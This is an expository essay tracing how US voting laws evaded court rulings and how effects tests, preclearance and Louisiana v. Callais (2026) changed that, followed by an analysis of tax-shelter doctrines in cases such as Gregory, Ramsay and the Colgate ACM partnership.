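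I. W. Lane, a Black resident of the village of Red Bird, was not on the list. According to *Lane v. Wilson* (1938), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, he testified that he had voted in 1910 and 1912. When he tried to register in October 1934, the registrar turned him away. Lane sued three county officials for $5,000 in damages. He lost in the first two courts, and the second found no proof that officials had applied the law unfairly.

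He had good reason to ask for money instead of registration. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), a Black man in Montgomery, Alabama, had asked a federal court to protect the voting rights of more than 5,000 people. The Supreme Court refused, partly because he claimed that the registration law was void, and the Court saw no way to order anyone registered under a void law. That reasoning gave the most protection to schemes that were discriminatory throughout.

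Lane won in the Supreme Court. Justice Frankfurter wrote in *Lane v. Wilson* (1939) that the amendment "nullifies sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination", including procedural burdens that leave the right to vote formally intact. He judged the 12-day registration period by its effect on people the state had already shut out once. The law had been in force for 23 years when the court struck it down, and it had barred people who missed the deadline from voting for all that time.

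### The white primary in Texas

Oklahoma reworded its restriction but kept the state in charge of it. Texas stated its racial rule openly and gradually moved responsibility for it away from the state. The Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments limit governments, so a private club could discriminate in ways that a legislature could not. In the one-party South, the winner of the Democratic primary nearly always won the general election, so a Black citizen who could vote only in the general election had almost no say in who governed him.

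In 1923 the Texas legislature passed a law barring Black people from voting in Democratic primaries. L. A. Nixon, a Black doctor in El Paso, sued, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in *Nixon v. Herndon* (1927) because it plainly violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Within months the legislature replaced it with a law that let each party's executive committee decide who could vote in its primaries. The Democratic committee admitted only white Democrats. Nixon sued again and won again, in *Nixon v. Condon* (1932), because the committee got its power from the state and was acting as its agent.

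About three weeks after the decision, the Democratic state convention passed a resolution limiting membership to white citizens, this time without the legislature's involvement. In *Grovey v. Townsend* (1935) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the resolution as the choice of a private association. The court overruled that decision in *Smith v. Allwright* (1944), holding that the state regulated primaries so closely that the party was acting for the state when it ran one.

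After that ruling, a whites-only group in Fort Bend County, Texas, the Jaybird Democratic Association, continued to hold its own vote before the official primary, as it had since 1889. Its winners then entered the Democratic primary and almost always won. The group used no state money or election machinery, and Black voters could take part in the official primary, but the outcome was usually settled by then. In *Terry v. Adams* (1953), eight of the nine justices held that this arrangement too violated the Fifteenth Amendment, but they disagreed about why.

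Alabama responded to *Smith* with the Boswell Amendment of 1946, which required applicants to understand and explain any article of the federal constitution. The court rejected it in a few lines in *Schnell v. Davis* (1949), citing *Lane* and *Yick Wo*.

| Device | Adopted | Struck down | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma's grandfather clause | 1910 | 1915 | 5 |
| Oklahoma's registration deadline | 1916 | 1939 | 23 |
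| Texas law barring Black voters from primaries | 1923 | 1927 | 4 |
| Texas law leaving the choice to party committees | 1927 | 1932 | 5 |
| Texas Democratic convention's resolution | 1932 | 1944 | 12 |
| Jaybird primary | 1889 | 1953 | 64, including 9 after *Smith* |
| Alabama's Boswell Amendment | 1946 | 1949 | 3 |

In both chains the replacements outlasted the original. They were harder to attack because each was a step further from an open racial ban by the state. New rules also took less time to write than to challenge. A legislature needed a few months and a party convention three weeks, while a voter had to wait until an official turned him away and then spend years in court. Between 1923 and 1944, Texas Democrats lacked a valid-looking rule excluding Black voters for only a few months in 1927 and those three weeks in 1932. Neither gap included a regular statewide primary, so Nixon's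 two victories in the Supreme Court did not open one to Black voters.

The Jaybird primary does not quite fit the pattern of a ban followed by a replacement, because it predated all the bans. It mattered more after 1944 because the alternatives were gone. Opponents of a ban do not always have to invent a new device, since a nearby county may already be using one.

### How much the laws changed

Historians most often cite figures from Louisiana, which had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. In 1898 it adopted a constitution that required voters to pass a literacy test or own property, imposed a poll tax, and included the grandfather clause. Black registration fell 96%, to a little over 5,000, by 1900 and to about 1,300 by 1904.

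Historians have disagreed about how much of the decline in Black voting the laws caused. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in *Southern Politics in State and Nation* (1949) that violence, fraud and economic pressure had already broken Black political power, and that the new constitutions largely formalized the result. J. Morgan Kousser replied in *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974). Using statistical estimates from election returns, he found that large numbers of Black men were still voting in much of the South in the 1880s, and that turnout fell sharply when states adopted the restrictions.

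Mississippi best supports Key's argument. The state's own supreme court said that a "semimilitary, semicivil uprising" had returned the white minority to power before the convention met. The court presented the new constitution partly as a cure for lawlessness, reasoning that a government that habitually ignored its own election law was teaching people to despise all law. The new rules in Mississippi mostly replaced force with a method that was more respectable and easier to maintain.

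Louisiana fits Kousser's explanation better, although the 130,000 names on the rolls overstate what Black voters had to lose, because planters and election officials controlled or miscounted many Black votes in the 1890s. Registration still gave a man the chance to vote freely and have his vote counted if the officials changed or two white factions competed for his support. The two explanations also depend on each other, since Mississippi's convention could write its rules only because violence had already determined who would choose the delegates.

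The laws had lasting effects. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the Supreme Court reviewed voter registration in the years after it struck down the white primary. The share of Black adults registered to vote rose from 4.4% in 1954 to 6.4% in 1964 in Mississippi, from 14.2% in 1958 to 19.4% in 1964 in Alabama, and from 31.7% in 1956 to 31.8% in 1965 in Louisiana. In each state, the white registration rate was higher by roughly 50 percentage points or more.

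By that time the courts had struck down the grandfather clauses and white primaries, but not the ordinary literacy test, which the Supreme Court had approved in *Guinn*. The test lasted in much of the South until Congress suspended it in the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Officials did not need to replace it, because a registrar could adjust it for each applicant, and each refusal looked like a separate judgment of one person's reading.

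### The boundary of Tuskegee

In 1957 the Alabama legislature passed Local Act No. 140, which changed the city limits of Tuskegee from a square to an irregular 28-sided shape. This put all but four or five of the city's roughly 400 Black voters, and no white voters, outside the new limits. Those voters could still vote in county and state elections, but not in city elections. The act described only the new boundaries and did not mention race.

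The lower courts dismissed the residents' lawsuit because, they held, a state may set city boundaries as it pleases. The Supreme Court reinstated it in *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960). Frankfurter, again writing for the court, said that the residents' allegations, if proved, would amount for practical purposes to a mathematical demonstration that the legislature's only concern was to fence Black voters out. Alabama had not identified any ordinary municipal purpose for the new boundary. The boundary's shape and the list of people it excluded were enough evidence without a confession like the one in *Ratliff*.

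The court had used the same argument about the date in Oklahoma's grandfather clause. It rules out every innocent explanation, leaving only the forbidden one. It worked in Tuskegee because the legislators wanted the harm and had no other use for the map.

It might not work against an institution pursuing a metric. Suppose a city used a computer program to find the boundary with the highest tax revenue per resident, and that boundary left out the same 400 voters because their houses were worth less. The map could look just as strange, and those voters would lose just as much, but the officials could offer the calculation, which would contain nothing about race, as their innocent explanation.

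## Judging voting laws by their effects, 1965 to 2026

Congress tried three times in eight years to end racial discrimination in voting through lawsuits. The Civil Rights Acts of 1957, 1960 and 1964 let the Justice Department sue officials who kept Black citizens off the rolls, gave it access to local voting records and sped up trials. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 barred a group of mostly Southern states from changing any election rule until someone outside the state had checked what the change would do, so Congress no longer relied on courts to strike down one discriminatory rule after another. South Carolina challenged the Act, and in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* the Supreme Court explained why Congress had given up on the older method.

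One voting suit could take 6,000 hours of work in the registration records, and local officials had many ways to delay it. Winning a suit often changed little. A federal appeals court ordered the registrars of Forrest County, Mississippi, to give Black applicants the same help they had given white ones, and to overlook the same minor errors. The state legislature promptly required every applicant to complete the form without help or error, and added a good-morals test. Other officials ignored court orders or closed their registration offices. In Dallas County, Alabama, which includes Selma, the Justice Department spent four years in court and won two findings of widespread discrimination. The number of registered Black voters rose from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black adults.

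Chief Justice Warren wrote that Congress could reasonably "shift the advantage of time and inertia" from the people who discriminated to their victims. The Act did this by keeping the old rule in force while lawyers argued about a new one, instead of leaving the new rule in force during the dispute, as the earlier method had.

### Preclearance

The Voting Rights Act's coverage formula applied to any state or county that used a literacy, education or character test on 1 November 1964, if fewer than half of its voting-age residents were registered then or voted in that month's presidential election. In August 1965 the formula covered Alabama, Alaska, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Virginia, 26 counties in North Carolina and one county in Arizona. Congress later extended it to Texas and other places.

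Covered places had to stop using their tests, and the Attorney General could send federal examiners to list qualified voters. Section 5 of the Act then froze the rest of their election law as it stood on 1 November 1964. To change anything, a state could submit the new rule to the Attorney General and wait 60 days for an objection, or ask a three-judge court in Washington, D.C., to approve it. Lawyers call this preclearance. The state had the burden of proof, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Voting Rights Act of 1965*, the new rule could have neither the purpose nor the effect of denying the vote because of race.

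An ingenious new device no longer had an advantage, because reviewers didn't compare it with a list of old ones. But harmless changes also had to wait for approval. South Carolina had moved the closing time of its polls from 6 p.m. to 7 p.m. in 1965, and that change needed approval though the Attorney General told the Court he had no objection to it. In 1969 the Court confirmed that section 5 applied to minor changes.

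Reviewers who judge a law by its effects need something to compare it with, and in *Beer v. United States* (1976) the Supreme Court chose the rule that the new law would replace. New Orleans elected five of its seven council members by district, and under its 1961 map Black residents were not a majority of registered voters in any of the five. A new map gave them a majority in one. The lower court rejected the map because Black residents, about 45% of the population, could have expected more. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that section 5 blocked only changes that left minority voters worse off than before.

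The "no worse than before" test is fairly easy to apply, since a reviewer has both maps and can compare them by counting. But it gave the least protection where past exclusion had been most thorough. A city whose Black residents had never elected anyone could adopt another map with the same result, unless the new map itself violated the Constitution.

### Registration and objections

Black registration rose quickly after 1965. The 1965 and 1967 figures below come from the Economic Policy Institute's *Black voter registration in selected southern states*, and the 1988 figures from the Justice Department's *Introduction To Federal Voting Rights Laws*. The last two columns give the white registration rate minus the Black rate, in percentage points.

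| State | Black registration, March 1965 | September 1967 | November 1988 | Gap in 1965 | Gap in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% | 68.4% | 49.9 | 6.6 |
| Georgia | 27.4% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 35.2 | 7.1 |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% | 77.1% | 48.9 | −2.0 |
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% | 74.2% | 63.2 | 6.3 |
| North Carolina | 46.8% | 51.3% | 58.2% | 50.0 | 7.4 |
| South Carolina | 37.3% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 38.4 | 5.1 |
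| Virginia | 38.3% | 55.6% | 63.8% | 22.8 | 4.7 |

Between 1965 and 1967 the rate rose by an average of 25 points in these seven states and 11 points in Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, which the formula did not cover at first. This comparison is crude because the uncovered states mostly started higher and had less room to improve. *Black Empowerment and White Mobilization* (Bernini, Facchini and colleagues, 2023) makes a more careful comparison using county records from 1956 to 1980, and finds that the Act raised both Black and white participation. White registration surged mainly where Black candidates had won seats on county commissions.

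The early jump probably came more from the suspended tests and the federal examiners than from preclearance, which was meant to stop states from undoing the gains. By 2004 the Justice Department had filed 1,116 objections, 626 of them after Congress renewed the Act in 1982. Many were to changes that left people free to vote but made their votes count for less, such as replacing district elections with citywide ones that a white majority would always win.

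### The four-fifths rule

Employment law was developing its own effects test. After *Griggs*, the case about Duke Power's diploma requirement, employers could be liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a requirement that is the same for everyone burdens one group much more heavily. In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting it, under which a hiring test was generally suspect if one group's pass rate was less than four fifths of the most successful group's.

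Say 60 of 100 white applicants pass a test and 40 of 100 Black applicants do. The ratio is

0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67,

which is below 0.8. At least 48 Black applicants would have to pass to clear the threshold. Falling short does not make the test illegal. The employer can still defend it by showing that it measures something the job requires, and the applicants can answer that another test would do as well with less harm.

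The threshold is itself a rule, so an employer can aim for it. Making the test harder in a way that fails ten more white applicants but no more Black applicants raises the ratio to 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, which meets the threshold without helping any Black applicant. The ratio is also unreliable in small groups. If three of five white applicants and two of five Black applicants pass, it is again 0.67, and one more Black applicant passing would raise it to 1.

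The Supreme Court refused to read an effects test into the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police had failed a written exam at about four times the rate of white applicants. The Court required proof of a discriminatory purpose but left Congress free to forbid harmful effects by statute. It required proof of purpose again the next year in *Arlington Heights*.

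### The results test of 1982

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act applied nationwide and let people sue over rules already in force. Its original wording closely followed the Fifteenth Amendment, so it was unclear whether plaintiffs had to prove discriminatory purpose. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), the Supreme Court's controlling opinion held that they did. Mobile, Alabama, elected its three commissioners citywide, and its Black residents, 35% of the population, had never elected a candidate of their choice. They lost because they could not show that the city intended that result. In her dissent from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Justice Kagan notes that private plaintiffs filed 60 such suits in the year before *Bolden* and 10 in the year after.

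Congress rewrote section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in 1982 to forbid any voting rule that "results in" a denial or abridgement of the vote on account of race. Senators who feared racial quotas held up the bill until Bob Dole proposed a compromise. Plaintiffs would have to show that minority voters had "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to take part and elect representatives of their choice, and the Act would state that no group had a right to seats in proportion to its numbers. The Senate committee wrote in its report that a rule's purpose was the wrong thing to test, and that officials could defeat such a test by putting false, innocent explanations on the record.

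*Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986) turned this wording into a procedure for district maps. Plaintiffs first had to show that the minority group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably shaped district, that its members tended to vote alike, and that white voters usually voted together to defeat the candidates the group preferred. A judge then looked at local circumstances, including past discrimination, racial appeals in campaigns, how often minority candidates won, and how good a reason the state had for its rule.

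Kagan's dissent in *Callais* illustrates the procedure's purpose with an imaginary state that has six districts. One is a circle in the middle where 90% of residents are Black, and the other five are 90% white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and attaches one to each of six new districts. If the districts have equal populations and everyone is Black or white, each new district is about 23% Black. Black voters used to choose one of the six representatives and now choose none, although they can all still vote. Under *Gingles*, the old circle would have satisfied the first condition, the voting pattern would have satisfied the other two, and the state's history would probably have met the rest of the test.

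### Innocent laws and racial decisions

Courts applying an effects test can strike down laws that nobody meant to be harmful. In *Davis* the Court worried that a constitutional effects test would cast doubt on many tax, welfare and licensing laws, since most things that cost money burden poorer groups more. Defenders reply that showing a disparity is only the first step in proving a violation. An employer can still justify an employment test, and courts considered the state's interest under *Gingles*. Courts applying a purpose test can make the opposite mistake and clear officials who meant harm and hid it.

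Whether it is worse to block an honest rule or to miss an evasive one depends largely on how common evasion is. If nine in ten of a legislature's new rules are attempts to keep people from voting, blocking all of its new rules does little damage to honest lawmaking. If only one in a thousand is such an attempt, nearly every rule the reviewers stop or delay is innocent. This reasoning supported covering only certain places, and later it counted against covering the same places forever.

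A more troubling objection is that people judged by racial outcomes start making decisions by race. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to captain. The pass rate was 64% for white candidates and 37.5% for Black candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and candidates who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against them by race, because it had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit.

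About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, and in 2022 the state drew a congressional map with one Black-majority district out of six. A federal judge found that section 2 probably required a second. The legislature wanted to protect its leading Republican incumbents, so it rejected the compact district the plaintiffs had proposed and drew one that ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, taking in Black neighbourhoods along the way. Other voters then sued, and a second court struck down the new map as a racial gerrymander. Justice Alito, writing for the majority in *Callais*, complained that courts had applied section 2 in a way that forced states into the discrimination the Constitution forbids.

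The *Ricci* majority itself supplied part of a reply when it said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all races before giving it. For voting, Kagan answers that nobody can tell whether a map has split up a Black community without knowing where Black voters live. She also argues that the *Gingles* conditions are self-limiting, because they become harder to meet as neighbourhoods integrate and voting becomes less polarized. This is a good answer to the charge that section 2 would sort voters by race forever, but a weaker answer to anyone who objects to even temporary sorting.

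### After *Shelby County*

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court effectively ended preclearance. It held 5–4 that Congress could no longer use a coverage formula based on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Section 5, the preclearance requirement, remained law but no longer applied anywhere, and Congress has not passed a new formula.

Chief Justice Roberts noted that the Attorney General had objected to 14.2% of proposed voting changes in the Voting Rights Act's first decade and 0.16% in the decade before Congress renewed it in 2006. The drop could mean that states had stopped trying to make discriminatory changes, or that they had stopped submitting changes they expected to be rejected. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, compared ending preclearance to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

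Within hours of the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in Shelby County v. Holder, Texas announced that it would enforce a photo-identification law that a federal court had refused to preclear the year before. In North Carolina, legislators had requested data on how Black and white residents voted. After the decision, they expanded a short identification bill to also cut early voting and end same-day registration, both of which Black voters used more than white voters did. A federal appeals court struck down the main provisions in 2016, saying they targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision". It held that lawmakers who single out Black voters because they vote Democratic are still discriminating on purpose. The challengers won under this purpose test, but it took them three years and unusually good evidence.

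Such laws have a smaller measured effect on turnout than either side tends to assume. *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* (Cantoni and Pons, 2021) compared states from 2008 to 2018 and found no significant drop in registration or turnout for any racial group. *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout* (Morris and Grange, Brennan Center, 2024) found that the gap between white and Black turnout grew nearly twice as fast in places that had lost preclearance as in similar places elsewhere. The two findings are compatible, since identification laws are only one kind of change to voting rules. Turnout also misses some harm, because people who wait longer in line or make a second trip for a document still count as having voted.

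With preclearance gone, opponents of these laws relied on section 2, but *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021) made section 2 claims much harder to win. Arizona discarded ballots that people cast in the wrong precinct. About 1% of Black, Hispanic and Native American election-day voters had done this, against 0.5% of other voters. Kagan, in dissent, emphasized that minority voters were twice as likely to lose their ballots, while the majority emphasized that the rule worked for at least 98% of every group. Both were right about the numbers. The ratio of the minority rejection rate to that of other voters is 2, while the ratio of their acceptance rates is 0.99 / 0.995, or about 0.995, far above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires.

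The Court upheld the rule and told judges to consider factors including how much a challenged rule burdens voters and whether it would have been normal in 1982. According to Kagan's *Callais* dissent, no section 2 suit against a restriction on casting ballots has succeeded since.

### *Louisiana v. Callais*

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's second map by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination and that Congress, in enforcing it, cannot change what it forbids. Section 2 therefore applies to a map only when the evidence supports a "strong inference" that the state drew it to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

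The majority kept the *Gingles* conditions but changed what plaintiffs have to show. They must now offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that serves all of the state's lawful goals as well as the state's own map does. Those goals include protecting incumbents and winning seats for a party, since the Court ruled in 2019 that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. Plaintiffs must also show racial voting patterns that party loyalty cannot explain.

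Alabama lost the Tuskegee case because it had no innocent explanation for its map. Under *Callais*, partisan advantage counts as an innocent explanation. In Kagan's imaginary state, the legislature can say that it wanted six Republican seats. Any map with a Black-majority district will have a Democratic seat, so the plaintiffs cannot offer a map with as many Republican seats, and they lose. A legislature can still lose under the new test if it harmed Black voters when another map would have done as much for its party, but no such map exists when the harm itself produces the partisan gain.

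The majority thought it was stopping the other side from evading the 2019 ruling. In a state where most Black voters are Democrats, people who want more Democratic seats can present a complaint about party as a complaint about race. That risk is real, but the old conditions would have screened out many purely partisan suits, because they already required a compact minority community and proof that white voters regularly outvoted it.

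Alito denied that plaintiffs must prove intent. In his example, a state's own computer program produces many maps with minority-majority districts, and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason. A court could then infer a racial motive without deciding what was in legislators' minds. He also allowed that claims could still succeed in cases like *Gingles*, where Black and white voters supported different candidates within one party. Kagan expects neither route to help plaintiffs much, because a state can nearly always name some goal that only its own map meets. In Just Security, Pamela Karlan argues that the decision reduces section 2 to a restatement of the constitutional ban on purposeful discrimination.

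### What remains in late 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) reported two weeks after the decision that some legislatures were already eliminating minority-majority districts in time for that year's elections. *Callais* also undid a court victory by Black voters in Mississippi that was to bring special elections for the state supreme court under new maps, as Bedillion (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*. In August a federal appeals court sent a 2023 ruling against Georgia's maps back for reconsideration, according to Rice, in *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters' redistricting win in Georgia*. An election-law expert told Schoenherr (2026), in *WashU Expert*, that the November midterm results may have softened the decision's immediate political impact but did not lessen its long-term consequences.

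The federal government has moved in the same direction, both in voting and elsewhere. The Justice Department changed sides in *Callais* between the first argument and the second, and asked the Court to strike down Louisiana's map. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability wherever the law allows. In December the Justice Department repealed its own regulations against practices with discriminatory effects in federally funded programmes. Congress wrote the *Griggs* test into the employment statute in 1991, and these actions don't repeal it, so workers can still sue without the government's help.

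Congress could respond to *Callais*, but it cannot restore the old test by statute if the Court thinks the Fifteenth Amendment does not allow it. The Congressional Research Service suggests measures that do not mention race, such as requiring independent commissions to draw congressional maps or forbidding states to redraw them mid-decade. A commission with no party to protect would have less reason to split up a Black community, and nobody would have to prove a legislature's motive for splitting it.

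## Tax shelters and the doctrines that look past legal form

For taxpayers, the metric is the size of the tax bill, and most want the lowest one the written rules allow. The leading American case on how far they can go concerns Evelyn Gregory, who in 1928 owned all the shares of United Mortgage Corporation. United held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. Gregory wanted to sell those shares and keep the money.

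If United had given her the Monitor shares directly, they would have counted as a dividend, and she would have owed tax on their full value of $133,333. Instead, on 18 September she set up a new company, Averill. Within three days United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all of its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares as its only shareholder and sold them. Averill did no other business.

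The Revenue Act of 1928 defined "reorganization" to include a company's transfer of some of its assets to another company that its own shareholders controlled immediately afterwards. Shareholders owed no tax on stock they received under a plan of reorganization, so Gregory reported no income when she got the Averill shares. When Averill was dissolved, she owed tax only on her gain. She subtracted $57,325 of what she had paid for United from the $133,333 and reported the remaining $76,008, part of it at the lower rate for capital gains. The tax commissioner said she owed another $10,678.

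In *Gregory v. Commissioner*, Steenhagen (1932) ruled for Gregory on behalf of the Board of Tax Appeals. He thought Congress had drafted the provisions so carefully that judges should treat them as "a literal expression of the taxing policy", and that Averill was still a company even though it existed only briefly. An appeals court reversed his decision, and in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court sided with the commissioner.

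Justice Sutherland wrote that the plan followed the terms of the definition, and that Gregory had the right to reduce her taxes by lawful means. He also said that a wish to avoid tax would not disqualify a real reorganization. But he read "plan of reorganization" to mean a plan to reorganize a business, and Gregory's plan was a way to transfer shares to her that had nothing to do with the business of either company.

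The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about Oklahoma's grandfather clause and the Tuskegee boundary, where the lack of an innocent explanation proved a forbidden aim. In Gregory's case, the Court used the lack of a business reason to decide what a word in a statute meant, so the obvious response for other taxpayers was to add some real business.

Some scholars think the Court got it wrong. Layser (2023), in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup*, discusses a paper in which the law professor David Elkins disputes the usual assumption that Gregory abused the reorganization rules. As Avi-Yonah summarizes the argument in *Gregory, Textualism, and Tax*, the judges should have considered whether she had merely picked the cheapest of several routes that flaws in the statute left open to her. On that view, it was up to Congress to fix the statute.

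### From the Duke of Westminster to *Ramsay*

Britain's highest court reached the opposite result in the same year. The Duke of Westminster could not deduct his servants' wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual payments promised in a formal deed. So he signed deeds promising his gardener and other staff weekly sums for seven years, whether or not they worked for him. He expected those who stayed not to claim their full wages on top. The House of Lords accepted the deeds at face value. Lord Tomlin wrote that every man is entitled, if he can, to arrange his affairs so that he owes less tax. Sutherland had agreed with that, but the Lords also refused to tax the payments according to their "substance" as wages.

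The Lords narrowed this principle in *Ramsay* (1981). A company with a taxable gain wanted a loss to set against it. It made two loans at 11% interest to a company whose shares it had bought, then used an option to raise the rate on one loan to 22% and cut the other to zero. The 22% loan became more valuable, and the company sold it for a profit that it claimed was exempt from tax. Its shares in the borrower lost about as much value, and it claimed that loss as a deduction. The Lords treated the series as one transaction that had produced neither a gain nor a loss, much as American judges do under the step transaction doctrine. Lord Wilberforce said that the *Westminster* principle required judges to accept genuine documents, but did not require them to consider each one apart from the plan it belonged to.

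Tax advisers studied the opinion to see what to change in their schemes. The judges had remarked that the transactions had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". McBarnet (2001) says in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* that the designers of later schemes wrote in a business purpose, recorded it in careful minutes, stretched out the timetable and added contingencies. In 1988 the Lords made contingencies more useful by holding, in *Craven v White*, that the doctrine covered later steps only if they were practically certain to follow at the time the first was taken. It was 2004 before they ruled, in a case about the insurer Scottish Provident, that judges could ignore a risk the parties had included to defeat the doctrine.

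### Creative compliance

Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, calls this creative compliance, which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating the policy behind it. She drew on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and on joint research with Christopher Whelan on company accounts. Advisers look for gaps in the law, exemptions they can fit a client's affairs into, and exact definitions and thresholds they can stay just inside or outside. They can argue over vague law too, but precise rules suit them particularly well because they can see from the wording exactly what to avoid.

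In the UK, employers and employees pay national insurance contributions on wages. Some financial firms began paying large bonuses in shares, which were exempt. The government extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognized exchange. Firms then switched to fine wine, which was not traded on a recognized exchange but could be sold for cash as easily as shares.

A more elaborate device, common in the 1980s, kept debts out of company accounts. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. The law counted company B as a subsidiary of A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on its board. To avoid meeting either condition, A would take half the shares and its bank the other half, and each would appoint half the directors. A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so on a board of four, A could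 win every vote by four to two, even though B was not legally its subsidiary.

Parliament responded in 1989 with a deliberately broad test of whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies switched to joint ventures owned 50–50, and each partner said it did not control the venture. Enforcement could also help the evaders. In 1981 a court had convicted directors for including in their accounts a company they had not finished buying, although they argued that they already controlled it. Advisers then cited the case as proof that directors had to leave these near-subsidiaries out.

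A new ban changes the boundary, but the client still has the same reason to get round it, and the adviser has already done most of the necessary work. Losing in court also has fairly mild consequences. McBarnet describes the legal argument behind a scheme as a kind of insurance against a charge of fraud, because a taxpayer who openly claimed to follow the law can lose without being branded a cheat.

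Designing a tax scheme and getting a senior barrister's opinion on it costs about the same whether the scheme saves £10,000 or £10 million, so it only pays for large sums or many customers. Ordinary institutions can still use some devices. When the UK proposed a sales tax on heating fuel, some universities sold their basement boilers to a separate company, which could reclaim the tax on fuel, and bought untaxed hot water from it.

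### How Colgate got a $98 million loss

In 1988 the Colgate-Palmolive Company made a capital gain of $104.7 million, mostly by selling a subsidiary. The next spring the investment bank Merrill Lynch offered it a plan to create a loss of about the same size. These figures come from *ACM Partnership v. CIR*, a Department of Justice brief opposing Supreme Court review. The brief presents the government's side, but its facts come from the lower courts' findings.

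The plan depended on an accounting rule. A seller's gain is normally the price minus the "basis", which is roughly what the seller paid. When a buyer pays in instalments of unknown size, nobody can calculate the gain in advance, so a Treasury regulation required the seller to spread the basis evenly over the years of payment. This is reasonable if the money arrives fairly evenly, but the plan made most of it arrive in the first year.

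Subsidiaries of Colgate and Merrill Lynch formed a partnership called ACM with Kannex, an affiliate of a Dutch bank. The partners put in $205 million, which ACM used to buy Citicorp notes in November 1989. It sold most of them 24 days later for $140 million in cash and a set of notes whose payments would vary with LIBOR, a market interest rate. ACM had a basis of about $175.5 million in what it sold. It spread this over six years, so its gain for the first year was

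140 − 175.5 / 6 ≈ $110.7 million.

No one had actually made that money, since ACM had exchanged the Citicorp notes for cash and LIBOR notes that together were worth about the same. The remaining $146.3 million of basis was attached to the LIBOR notes, which were worth roughly $35 million, so selling them would produce a loss that cancelled the gain. But Kannex owned most of the partnership when the gain appeared, and Colgate owned nearly all of it when most of the loss did.

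| Step | Rule it used | Result on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Give Kannex 82.6% of the partnership and Colgate 17.1% | Partners share gains in proportion to ownership, and Kannex owed no U.S. tax | $91.5 million of the gain went untaxed |
| Buy privately placed notes | Such notes were eligible for instalment accounting | ACM could use the special method |
| Sell for cash plus LIBOR notes | An instalment sale needs at least one payment after the year ends | The sale qualified, with an unknown total price |
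| Deduct one sixth of the basis | The regulation spread basis evenly over the payment years | A large early gain and a large later loss |
| Buy out Kannex in 1991 | Partners may sell their shares | Colgate and its subsidiary held 99.7% |
| Sell the last LIBOR notes for $11 million | A loss is the remaining basis minus the price | An $85.0 million loss, nearly all Colgate's |
| Apply the loss to 1988 | Companies could carry capital losses back three years | It offset the original gain |

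Colgate had already claimed a net loss of $13.5 million for 1989 from selling some LIBOR notes that ACM had passed to Colgate's subsidiary. Its claimed losses totaled about $98 million, which would save about $33 million in tax at the 34% corporate rate. The transactions cost it less than $6 million. Merrill Lynch could also reuse the design. In *Saba P'ship v. Commissioner*, a U.S. Tax Court case, the manufacturer Brunswick had used two partnerships that likewise sold notes for 80% cash and 20% LIBOR notes.

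The Tax Court compared ACM's investment with the bank account that had held the money. In 24 days the Citicorp notes earned $3,500 more than the account would have, and Colgate's share of that was $600. Colgate would have recovered its costs on the LIBOR notes only if interest rates had immediately risen by four or five percentage points and stayed there for five years. In *ACM Partnership v. Commissioner IRS (Part II)*, the appeals court agreed that the exchange had no effect on ACM's net economic position. The court treated ACM as if it had bought the LIBOR notes directly with cash, which made the special accounting method unavailable. It allowed only the real loss of about $6 million.

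### Three ways to count Compaq's profit

Judges cannot always settle a tax shelter case by looking for a profit. In September 1992 an investment firm acting for the computer maker Compaq bought ten million certificates for shares in Royal Dutch Petroleum and sold them back to the seller, in 46 trades that took a little over an hour. Compaq owned the certificates just long enough to collect a dividend of $22.5 million, from which the Netherlands withheld $3.4 million in tax. The certificates were worth less without the dividend, so Compaq lost $20.7 million on the trades, including fees.

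Compaq made $1.9 million before tax, and $3.4 million of Dutch tax turned that profit into a $1.5 million loss. But U.S. law let it subtract the Dutch tax from its American tax bill. After that credit and about $0.6 million of U.S. tax on the profit, Compaq had a net gain of about $1.2 million.

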